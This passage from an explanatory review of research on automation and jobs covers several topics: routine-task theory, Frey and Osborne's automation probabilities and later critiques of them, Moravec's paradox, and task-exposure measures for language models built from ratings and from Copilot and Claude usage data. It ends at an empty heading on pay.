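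Researchers disagree about which jobs displaced routine workers moved into. Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets and found that places with more routine work in 1980 later lost more of it. Among people without any college education, growth in low-paid non-routine jobs offset the entire loss. Among those with some college education, young people mostly moved into high-paid non-routine jobs, while older people mostly moved into low-paid ones.

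In *Task reallocation*, Scotese (2022) used a US survey to follow people who were young in 1979. Of those without a college degree who left routine work, 45% to 64%, depending on the type of routine work, entered occupations that rank in the top tenth for some kind of abstract task. Another 17% to 23% entered non-routine physical work. Moves into abstract work mostly brought higher pay, while moves into physical work brought pay losses that grew over time.

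Method probably explains part of the difference. Autor and Dorn measured the make-up of local workforces, including new entrants, whereas Scotese followed one generation through its career, when many people get promoted anyway. Scotese also used many separate measures of abstract work, so an occupation could count as abstract in more ways. Scotese cites Hunt and Nunn (2022) as disputing even the growth of low-wage employment.

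Poland doesn't fit this pattern. In *Do entrants take it all?*, Hardy, Keister and Lewandowski (2015) found that routine cognitive work there increased between 1996 and 2014, while both routine and non-routine manual work declined. Clerks stayed at about 7% of employment. Meanwhile, agriculture's share fell from 22.1% to 11.5%, and the number of graduates rose sharply. A country moving people from farms to offices can gain clerical work even as computers make each clerk more productive. However, the researchers used American task ratings, so they could have missed differences in Polish clerks' work.

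Zilian, Zilian and Jäger (2021), in *Labour market polarisation revisited*, found a shift towards higher skills in Austrian job vacancies between 2007 and 2017, but no polarization. Their data cover 40% to 60% of vacancies and under-represent skilled jobs. Coverage of skilled jobs improved over the decade, which could have produced some of the shift. The data also start after the 1990s, when earlier researchers had found the strongest polarization.

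### How a better tool can shrink an occupation

A machine can reduce employment in routine occupations without taking over any whole task. *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016* (Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues) gives the example of the IBM Selectric, an electric typewriter introduced in 1961. It jammed less than earlier machines, and later versions could correct errors. Secretaries still did the typing, but an office needed fewer of them for the same number of pages. Those who remained spent more time planning and communicating.

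In their model, the effect on an occupation's employment depends on how much it uses the improved skill:

$$\frac{\partial\ln f(J)}{\partial\ln A_i}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left[S_i(J)-\bar S_i\right]$$

Here $f(J)$ is employment in job $J$, $A_i$ is the productivity of skill $i$, $S_i(J)$ is that skill's share of the worker's skills and $\bar S_i$ is the average share across all workers. $\varepsilon$ reflects how easily buyers replace one occupation's output with another's, and is negative when they are reluctant to do so. Suppose $\varepsilon=-1$ and typing makes up 40% of a secretary's skills, compared with an average of 10% across all workers. A 10% rise in typing productivity then reduces secretarial employment by about 1.5%. If buyers switched readily to the cheaper output, $\varepsilon$ would be positive and secretarial employment would rise.

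Cavounidis and colleagues used employment changes to estimate how quickly the productivity of different skills had grown. They found rapid growth for routine cognitive skills and finger dexterity, and slow growth for abstract and social skills. This result supports the routine view using a different method, but it depends on their assumption that demand is inelastic.

One of their results fits poorly with the table's non-routine socio-cognitive cell. Workers moved into both occupations that rely on abstract skills and occupations that rely on social skills from 1959 to 1983, but only towards social skills from 1995 to 2017. Employment trends in the two kinds of non-routine mental work had therefore begun to diverge well before LLMs.

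### Patents and workers' earnings

Most of this evidence concerns occupations or places, but *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened to individual workers. It estimates each worker's exposure to new technology by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, and matches these estimates with US administrative records of earnings. It also separates technologies that save labour from those that augment it.

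Kogan and colleagues report that exposure to labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of both blue-collar and white-collar workers, across ages and pay levels. This is some of the best evidence that machines can harm workers in either skill group. It does not show that workers were harmed because their tasks were routine, since the study measures exposure by the similarity between patents and tasks, routine or not. Earnings can also fall because of lower pay or fewer hours, not only because of lost jobs.

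The results for labour-augmenting technology are harder to reconcile with the 2003 model, in which non-routine workers gain from machines that complement them. Total pay in the affected groups rose, but mainly because employers hired more people. Existing workers earned less, although new entrants earned more. The losses fell mostly on white-collar, older and higher-paid workers. Kogan and colleagues think some of these workers' expertise was tied to older technology and lost value, so an experienced engineer could be worse off even though demand for engineers had risen.

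In slides for *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, Kogan and colleagues use two centuries of patents to show that exposed occupations consistently lost employment and wages. They also report that the most exposed occupations changed over time, so no one group, routine or otherwise, was always the most exposed.

### Is "routine" defined after the fact?

The claim that machines replace routine tasks is close to true by definition if a routine task is one that a programmed machine can do. Anyone could label tasks routine after machines had replaced them. Autor and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they measured routine work in 1960 and used it to predict computer use in 1997. But to do so they had to use ratings such as finger dexterity, which don't measure whether a task can be programmed.

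People often use repetition to judge how routine a task is, but it isn't a very good measure. RAND (2023), a US research organisation, found that the tasks people do less often have the highest exposure to technology patents. This suggests that how often people do a task is a poor guide to whether technology will affect it. The finding doesn't show that machines have replaced rare tasks, since a patent may describe a tool for the worker.

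Repetition has also increased in jobs that the index does not count as routine. *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, a study by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, compares employment in 15 EU countries with surveys of how people work. It reports that employment moved away from routine occupations while work became more routine. An index that fixes each occupation's content in 1980 would record only the shift in employment.

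### Complexity and pay

Another objection is that the index captures how demanding a job is. Zilian and colleagues cite work by Caines and colleagues, who found that routine intensity did not significantly predict wages or wage growth once they accounted for the complexity of tasks. Haslberger, a social scientist at Oxford, argues that existing measures have serious flaws, and used European survey data from 2000 to 2015 to build separate indices of routine intensity and complexity. This fits with Frank's finding that a routine measure does little to improve wage predictions once the socio-cognitive score is included.

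The 2013 formula has this problem built in, because it rates a more demanding job as less routine even when the mix of tasks is the same. If an occupation's routine, manual and abstract scores all double, its RTI falls by ln 2, about 0.69.

This is a good reason not to use routine intensity to explain why some jobs pay more than others. It is a weaker objection to the claim about automation, because wages and employment can change independently. Software may also be unable to do a complex task because nobody can write down the rules for it, in which case the explanations based on complexity and routineness overlap.

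### Trade and offshoring

Clerical and production jobs could have declined because the work moved abroad. Autor and Dorn include offshoring in their explanation, since a task that someone can specify for a computer can often be specified for a foreign supplier too. Automation and offshoring therefore affect many of the same occupations, and a high RTI does not indicate which one caused a decline.

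Cavounidis and colleagues cite a 2014 study of 16 European countries in which Goos and colleagues found that technology played a much bigger role than offshoring. The method Cavounidis and colleagues use allows demand to change by industry, as it would if imports replaced an industry's products, and they still find rapid productivity growth in routine skills.

Trade with China, however, clearly mattered for American factories. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. They compared trade with computerisation directly in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015). Total employment fell in areas that competed with Chinese imports. In areas with a lot of routine work, employment shifted towards high-paid and low-paid occupations but did not fall overall. Routine intensity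 thus seems to explain which occupations people work in better than it explains how many people have jobs.

### Polanyi's paradox and machine learning

The argument that non-routine work is safe from automation rests on an observation by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. A good driver, for example, cannot explain every judgement, and studying the theory of the motor car does not make anyone a good driver. Autor and colleagues concluded that if people cannot state the rules for a task, programmers cannot write them into software, so the task stays with people.

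Autor and colleagues acknowledged two ways around this in footnotes. An employer can simplify the surroundings so that the task no longer requires judgement. A robot that cannot find a windscreen in a cluttered garage can fit one if every windscreen arrives in exactly the same position. Whether a physical task is routine therefore depends partly on how the employer has arranged the workplace.

The other way is machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples. To build a program that reads handwritten cheques, engineers collect many images of digits and label each with the right answer. The program guesses, compares its guess with the label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, it can read handwriting that was not in the examples, even though nobody has written rules for recognising each digit. In 2003, Autor and colleagues could reasonably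 set this technique aside, because it had played little part in the computerisation they were studying. At the time, speech recognition could handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wrote that non-routine mental work did not "(yet)" lend itself to computers, and that very few programs could draw inferences, solve new problems or construct a persuasive argument. LLMs now do all three, having learned from text written by people who mostly could not have explained how they wrote it.

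Whether software can take over a task therefore depends less than it used to on whether someone can state the rules. With machine learning, it depends more on whether there are enough examples to learn from, or a reliable way to score the machine's attempts. Software development meets both conditions, since a huge amount of code has been published and a program can be run to check whether it works. The developer's job is non-routine under the 2003 scheme, but that no longer gives much reason to think it is safe.

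## The view that physical work is most at risk

Forecasters in the 2010s usually expected machines to first take over low-paid work with little social or creative content. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is the best-known statement of this view. The paper, published in a journal in 2017, began with a problem that machine learning raised for the routine view. Driving in city traffic had been one of the 2003 examples of non-routine work, but in 2010 Google announced self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task, routine or not, unless it ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks".

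"Physical work is most at risk" is only a rough summary of their forecast. One of the bottlenecks to automation was physical, and they also considered most office clerks at risk.

### Three bottlenecks

The physical bottleneck was perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble recognising objects in cluttered spaces, handling irregular ones and recovering after dropping something. Homes were especially difficult, while factories and warehouses already had room for large wheeled machines. Employers could sometimes get round the problem. Kiva Systems, for example, stuck bar codes on warehouse floors so its robots could read their exact position. Even so, Frey and Osborne thought engineers were unlikely to solve these problems fully within a decade or two.

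They define creative intelligence as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. Programs could already produce new work, including drawings and music in the style of particular composers. The hard part was to define what people value in clear enough terms to write into a program. Social intelligence covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Programs struggled to recognise human emotions in real time and had failed to convince judges that they were human, even in typed conversation.

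Frey and Osborne kept the production function of the 2003 model but changed which labour computers cannot replace. Instead of all non-routine work, they counted only

$$L_{NS}=\sum_i\left(L_{PM,i}+L_{C,i}+L_{SI,i}\right)$$

where $L_{PM}$, $L_C$ and $L_{SI}$ are labour in perception and manipulation, creative tasks and social tasks. All other work became "susceptible", including non-routine work such as legal writing and truck driving.

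### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

To turn this into numbers, Frey and Osborne first labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, with help from machine-learning researchers. They read the O*NET task descriptions and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work if enough data were available. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought every task was automatable, and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers, dishwashers and accountants got a 1, and nurses, clergy and civil engineers got a 0.

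They then chose nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

For most of these, they used O*NET's level ratings, which come with examples. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

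None of the nine variables measures reasoning, writing or mathematics, so a job that depends on those skills but needs little originality or persuasion could look easy to automate. Only the question about cramped spaces comes close to measuring perception.

The last step was a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine ratings relate to the labels. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar ratings should get similar scores. It gives each occupation a score $f$ and converts it to a probability:

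$$P(\text{automatable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of ½. Bookkeeping clerks had a probability of 0.98, equivalent to a score of about 3.9, and registered nurses had a probability of 0.009, or a score of about −4.7. The model also gives probabilities closer to ½ for occupations unlike any of the 70. A probability near ½ can therefore mean either mixed evidence or little evidence.

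To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it rated the first as more likely to be automatable about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the labels were consistent with the O*NET ratings, but only later events could show whether the labels were right.

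The final model's estimates sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. Researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable and surveyors as automatable, but the model estimated the probability of automation at 0.94 for waiters and 0.38 for surveyors. Frey and Osborne treated the labels as imperfect measurements that the model could correct. But the researchers may have been right about waiters, and the nine variables may have missed what makes the job hard to automate.

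### Which occupations looked vulnerable

Frey and Osborne found that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, 19% was in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% was in occupations below 0.3. The high-risk group included most transport and logistics workers, most office and administrative staff, and production workers, as well as many people in services, sales and construction. The table gives examples, sorted by the kind of skill each occupation seems to mainly use.

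| Risk in 2013 | Mainly socio-cognitive | Mainly sensory-physical |
|---|---|---|
| High | Telemarketers (0.99), bookkeeping clerks (0.98), accountants (0.94) | Restaurant cooks (0.96), roofers (0.90), heavy truck drivers (0.79) |
| Medium | Computer programmers (0.48), interpreters and translators (0.38) | Cleaners (0.66), hand packers (0.38), plumbers (0.35) |
| Low | Software developers (0.04 for applications), lawyers (0.04), primary school teachers (0.004) | Firefighters (0.17), electricians (0.15) |

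Hand packers had a much lower probability of automation than bookkeeping clerks. The high-risk occupations shared a low demand for creative and social skills. This pattern is clearer in the average ratings for each risk group.

| O*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
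| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |

Frey and Osborne's model gave physical skill much less protective weight than creative or social skill, which is why people remember their forecast as a warning about physical work. Low-risk occupations needed more originality but less dexterity than higher-risk ones. Frey and Osborne still thought that the need for perception and manipulation would delay the automation of medium-risk jobs, such as installation and repair.

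Occupations with a higher probability of automation also tended to have lower pay and fewer graduates. Frey and Osborne therefore expected the next machines to replace mainly low-paid work, including service jobs, which would be a break with job polarization.

The 47% was the share of people in occupations that machines could take over entirely, "perhaps a decade or two" later. Frey and Osborne said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance.

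### Why other researchers got 9% and 14%

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Other researchers applied these American probabilities to jobs abroad, which put 35% of jobs at risk in Finland and 59% in Germany. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people with the same occupation often do different tasks. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do in their own jobs.

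Arntz and colleagues first matched the American workers in the survey to the 2013 probabilities. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each worker matched several detailed occupations, each with its own probability. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted the probability from a worker's tasks and from characteristics such as education, income and firm size. They gave more weight to the possible values closest to the prediction, fitted the regression again and repeated this until the weights settled. They then applied the fitted regression to workers in 20 other countries.

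Only 9% of American workers had jobs with at least a 70% probability of automation, which was also the average across the 21 countries studied. The estimates ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Arntz and colleagues attribute the difference to hard-to-automate tasks within supposedly high-risk occupations. Bookkeeping clerks had an estimated 98% probability of automation in 2013, but in a separate US survey only 24% did their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the figures were 92% and 4%.

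The cut-off also exaggerates the gap. Suppose half of all workers have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is 0.5, and 50% of workers are at high risk. If better information about tasks moves the two groups to 0.65 and 0.35, the average is still 0.5, but nobody is at high risk. The worker-level estimates similarly had fewer very high and very low values, though this could partly be a side effect of the method, because regression predictions are usually less extreme than the data behind them. The fall from 47% to 9% therefore doesn't mean that the average job was five times safer than Frey and Osborne estimated.

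In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) also estimated the risk for individual jobs but stayed closer to the original method. They used the survey's Canadian sample because it records occupations in more detail (Quintini, 2019). They kept the same labelled occupations and similar bottlenecks, then used the results to predict risk in other countries.

The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) summarises their findings for 32 countries. About 14% of jobs had at least a 70% probability of being automated, with the share ranging from 6% in Norway to a third in Slovakia. Another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%, so a cut-off of 50% would have classed 46% of jobs as at risk instead of 14%.

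Both studies built on the original judgements about what machines could do, so neither was an independent check on them. They also did not overturn the forecast about who was most vulnerable. Arntz and colleagues found much higher risk among workers with little education and low incomes in every country they studied. Risk was also higher in jobs that involve using fingers and hands, and lower in jobs that involve cooperating with colleagues or influencing people.

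Frey and Osborne later criticised estimates that count how many of a job's tasks machines can do. Their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, gives the example of lamplighters. Electric lamps made the job simpler, and control from substations then made most lamplighters unnecessary, without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp post. Similarly, some of a bookkeeping clerk's conversations may take place only because a person handles the invoices.

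Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, make a related argument about AI agents that carry out a whole sequence of tasks. If one person could correct the mistakes of fifty bookkeeping agents, an employer might abolish the clerk's job instead of keeping clerks for the remaining tasks. This hypothetical example shows why a job may disappear even if some of its tasks are hard to automate. It doesn't justify the 47% figure, however, because it doesn't show how often employers can reorganise work in this way.

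*What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, a later OECD paper, surveyed AI experts about roughly 100 skills and abilities instead of whole occupations, then used O*NET to link their answers to jobs. This approach is more detailed, but skills are still only indirect evidence of which tasks machines can do.

### What generative AI changed

The estimates from 2013 to 2018 are all based on judgements about technology before LLMs. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne asked whether the three bottlenecks still applied now that AI could write essays, produce images and help programmers.

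Frey and Osborne thought AI had weakened the social bottleneck wherever people deal with each other remotely. For example, Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. Their new rule of thumb was that AI can potentially do any task that people can do remotely. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person and on long relationships, although whether such work resists automation is a separate question. They also expected travel agents to vanish, though their 2013 model had put the occupation's probability of automation at only 0.10.

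They also thought AI had weakened the creative bottleneck, but only for work that recombines existing ideas. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". The reasoning was that developers can train AI towards a clear goal, such as a high score in a game, but cannot easily define the goal when they want something entirely new. This judgement concerned the models of 2023 and is a poor guide to what later ones can create.

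The physical bottleneck had changed least. Computer vision had improved, but Frey and Osborne still considered tasks requiring complex perception and manipulation relatively safe from automation. One reason they gave was that mistakes matter more in the physical world, since someone can correct an invented reference in an essay but cannot undo a fatal car crash.

Frey and Osborne did not expect generative AI to cause widespread job losses soon. They compared it to satellite navigation, which let Uber drivers with little knowledge of a city compete with experienced taxi drivers. Frey and colleagues had earlier found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived. Writers and designers could similarly keep their jobs but earn less as AI helped novices compete with them.

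Part of this argument is already out of date. Frey and Osborne assumed that a person would have to write each prompt, then choose and edit the result. The agents that Gupta and Kumar describe take a goal, plan the steps, check their own output and deliver finished work. Frey and Osborne also doubted that larger models alone would extend automation much further.

Frey and Osborne's judgement about physical work has held up better. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson write in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) that humanoid robots have yet to show that they can contribute to meaningful manipulation tasks, although recent investment could change that quickly. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected engineers to make gradual progress on the obstacles to automating physical work first, with creative and social work following in a second wave. Instead, AI could write, draw and hold a conversation before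 robots could reliably handle irregular objects.

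## The view that language models expose socio-cognitive work

For most of the 2010s, forecasters treated a degree and a professional job as good protection against automation. Many researchers now argue that LLMs have shifted exposure to those jobs. LLMs take in and produce text, and much of the work of lawyers, analysts, programmers and managers is reading and writing. They already do this work on computers, so employers can pass some of it to an AI system without installing machinery or rearranging a building.

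### Robots, software and AI affect different occupations

Evidence that AI would affect different workers from earlier machines predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared the wording of patents with that of job tasks, as Kogan and colleagues later did, but scored each technology separately. Webb first tested the method on industrial robots and software. Employment and wages fell over the relevant periods in the occupations it marked as highly exposed, which is some reason to trust the method.

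Robot patents overlapped most with low-paid work, software patents with middle-paid work and AI patents with highly skilled work. A bookkeeping clerk can therefore be very exposed to software but barely to robots, and a single "probability of automation" for each occupation hides that difference. However, the AI patents Webb studied predate LLMs, and a patent describes what an inventor hoped to build, which may not be what employers can buy.

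### Moravec's paradox and the supply of text

The usual explanation for why AI would reach skilled mental work before simple physical work is Moravec's paradox, the observation that engineers find it easier to build machines that reason than machines that perceive and move. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traces it to an early disappointment with robots. By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. When researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University had computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the pieces would have been complex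 and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain do both extremely well. We overlook the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it. Moravec estimated that ordinary computers in 1991 were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

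Moravec's observation has held up better than some of the conclusions he drew from it. He thought common sense was also hard for machines, and gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. An LLM doesn't make that mistake. He also expected mass-produced, general-purpose robots within about a decade, and machines with most human abilities only in the 2030s, after robots had learned to perceive and move.

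Data probably explains much of the difference. Developers train an LLM by having it repeatedly predict the next word in existing text. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. People had already published an enormous amount of argument, instruction, computer code and everyday common sense, all of which could serve as training material.

No comparable record exists of what people do with their hands. A recipe includes the step of chopping an onion but not how hard to press or what to do when the onion slips. Someone has to collect that information in real time, by operating a robot or attaching sensors to a person, and mistakes can break things. The internet therefore widened the gap that Moravec described, because it gave machines far more data about reasoning than about movement.

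### Scoring abilities

Researchers have three main ways to turn this argument into scores for occupations, based on the abilities workers need, the tasks they do, or how people actually use AI.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, took the ability-based approach. They started from an index they had published in 2021, which links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, to the 52 abilities in O\*NET. Survey respondents recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Felten and colleagues add up these ratings to get a score $A_j$ for each ability $j$, then average the abilities that an occupation $k$ requires:

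$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\alpha_i\,x_{ij}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the rated link between application $i$ and ability $j$, and $L_{jk}$ and $I_{jk}$ are the ability's prevalence and importance in the occupation. In the 2021 index, every application has a weight $\alpha_i$ of 1. For the language version, Felten and colleagues set every weight to 0 except the one for language modelling.

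As an invented example, suppose language modelling has a link of 0.9 to written expression and 0.1 to trunk strength. If a clerk's job gives these abilities combined weights of 12 and 2, its score is (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2) / 14, or 0.79. A packer's job with weights of 4 and 12 scores 0.30.

Telemarketers ranked highest in the language version. The next nineteen occupations included fourteen kinds of university and college teacher, in subjects from English literature to library science, as well as judges and psychologists. Felten and colleagues say that LLMs could assist exposed workers or replace them. A telemarketer might read out prompts that an LLM writes during the call, or a bot might make the call instead.

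The two versions of the index have a correlation of 0.979, so removing nine of the ten applications barely changed the ranking. This suggests that the index mostly sorts occupations by how far they rely on mental rather than physical abilities, whatever the kind of AI. The 52 abilities also don't include negotiation or caring for others, which O\*NET lists elsewhere. The index can therefore show that socio-cognitive work is exposed in general, but not whether the exposure comes from reasoning or from dealing with people.

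### Scoring tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took the task-based approach. Theirs is the 2023 benchmark that Mouchel and colleagues built on, with its test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes. Raters gave each task one of these labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** an LLM would not save that much time, or the task needs a lot of personal interaction. Cleaning and repairing faulty products is an example.
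- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone would be enough, as in writing and editing text or code, translating, or summarising a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure through added software:** a chatbot alone would not be enough, but it is easy to imagine a product built on an LLM that would be. Examples include searching a company's own records and suggesting replies to a customer service agent during a call.

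Eloundou and colleagues used a separate label, E3, for tasks that need AI to read or create images, but merged it with E2 for their analysis. Some of their examples are generous. They put negotiating contracts under E2, reasoning that each side could write down its position and an LLM could help settle the dispute. They also put prescribing drugs for allergies under E2, although a doctor still has to make the final decision.

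An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task ½ and an E0 task 0. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores. Tasks that O\*NET calls "core" usually count twice as much as "supplemental" ones. The table applies the method to four of a software developer's tasks. The labels and weights are illustrative, and a real score would use the full task list.

| Software developer's task | Weight | Label | Score |
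|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors in existing software | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Analysing what users need | 2 | E2 | ½ |
| Conferring with engineers on design | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Monitoring equipment | 1 | E0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 3 and the weights add up to 7, so the developer's exposure is 3/7, or 0.43. Counting only E1 tasks would give 0.29, and counting E2 tasks in full would give 0.57. For a hand packer with four equally weighted tasks, recording product information scores ½ and the other three tasks score 0, so the packer's exposure is 0.13.

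Eloundou and colleagues labelled some of O\*NET's tasks and work activities themselves and hired annotators to label the rest. These annotators had experience reviewing OpenAI's models but didn't necessarily know the occupations they were rating. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, produced a second set of labels for all 19,265 tasks. There is disagreement about how far such labels can be trusted and whether ½ is the right weight.

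According to the 2023 results, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Most of this exposure depended on software that developers had yet to build. With a chatbot alone, the human ratings put only 3% of workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed, compared with up to 49% if every E2 task counted in full.

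Exposure generally rose with the preparation a job requires. The average score was 0.06 in occupations that people can learn within three months, such as dishwashing, and 0.47 in those that take two to four years, such as database administration. It was slightly lower, at 0.43, in the occupations with the longest preparation, such as law and pharmacy. Apprenticed trades averaged just 0.04, so training in physical work can protect people from exposure.

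The scores also support Webb's distinction between technologies. With other measures held constant, an occupation 50 points higher on Webb's 100-point scale of robot exposure scored about 0.19 lower on LLM exposure, while one 50 points higher on his AI scale scored only about 0.03 higher. Patents from the 2010s were apparently of little use for predicting which skilled jobs would be exposed to LLMs.

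Exposure rose with the importance of some socio-cognitive skills and fell with that of others. Eloundou and colleagues regressed exposure on the importance of eleven skills, each scaled from 0 to 1. Going from 0 to 1 raised expected exposure by 0.62 for programming and 0.47 for writing, but lowered it by 0.23 for science and 0.20 for critical thinking. In 2023, then, the exposed part of socio-cognitive work was mainly producing text and code.

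### Measuring what people use AI for

Such ratings are still opinions about what a machine could do. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, looked instead at about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They had an LLM match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations.

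They did the matching twice, for what the user wanted to achieve and for what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, the user's goal is a repair, while the AI's action is an explanation. In 40% of conversations the two lists of activities had nothing in common. For user goals, the applicability score of occupation $i$ is

$$a_i^{\text{user}}=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f_j\ge 0.0005\right]\,c_j\,s_j\,w_{ij}$$

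The first term equals 1 if activity $j$ makes up at least 0.05% of all use, and 0 otherwise. $c_j$ is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, $s_j$ is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity, and $w_{ij}$ is the activity's importance to the occupation. Suppose an activity makes up half of a job, with a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, and nobody uses Copilot for the other half. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate a similar score for AI actions, giving physical tasks less weight because a chatbot can't perform them, and then average the two scores.

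The score depends heavily on the 0.05% threshold, so only comparisons between occupations mean much. The next table compares Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities with the scores for the groups that contain the four running examples.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Copilot applicability of its group, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.04 | 0.29 (computer occupations) |
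| Bookkeeping clerk | 0.98 | 0.24 (financial clerks) |
| Registered nurse | 0.009 | 0.13 (practitioners who diagnose or treat) |
| Hand packer | 0.38 | 0.07 (material movers) |

The two columns measure different things, but their rankings can still be compared. Developers went from nearly the least exposed of the four occupations to the most exposed, while packers went from second most exposed to least. Clerks ranked near the top in both columns.

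In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to Microsoft data on 105,000 conversations from one week in February with M365 Copilot, the workplace version. Every broad family of information work scored 0.40 or more, led by computer and mathematical jobs at 0.64, and every family of physical work scored 0.25 or less. Handling objects and general physical activity, which make up 23% of all work in the US economy, had effectively no Copilot use.

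Much socio-cognitive work was also missing. In a sample from banks, the activities that never reached the threshold, including negotiating contracts, account for an estimated 37% of the industry's work. The data cover only the chat window, so they leave out the use of Copilot inside documents and emails.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), writing for Anthropic, turned records of Claude use into a measure they call observed exposure. It counts only tasks that are classed as exposed in the 2023 ratings and that enough people use Claude for at work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they share with Claude get half. A job with 40% of its time in handed-over tasks, 40% in shared tasks and 20% in tasks Claude isn't used for would score 40% + 20%, or 60%.

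Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives came next, and data entry keyers were at 67%. 30% of American workers were in occupations with zero observed exposure, because their tasks rarely appeared in the data.

| Measure | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, human ratings | Survey researchers (84%), writers (83%), interpreters and translators (82%), public relations specialists (81%) | 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including stonemasons, short-order cooks, roofers' helpers and athletes |
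| Tomlinson and colleagues, occupational groups | Media and communication workers (0.38), sales representatives for services (0.35), information and record clerks (0.33) | Forest and conservation workers (0.03), grounds maintenance workers (0.04), home health aides and nursing assistants (0.04) |
| Anthropic, observed exposure | Computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives, data entry keyers (67%) | Cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers (0%) |

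The measures disagree about which occupations are most exposed, partly because people use different products for different things. Claude's users, for instance, do a lot of coding. The measures agree much more about which occupations are least exposed. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between their scores and the 2023 ratings after weighting occupations by employment. In Anthropic's data, tasks that raters scored 1 made up 68% of Claude use, and tasks they scored 0 made up only 3%.

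### Are the exposed workers well paid?

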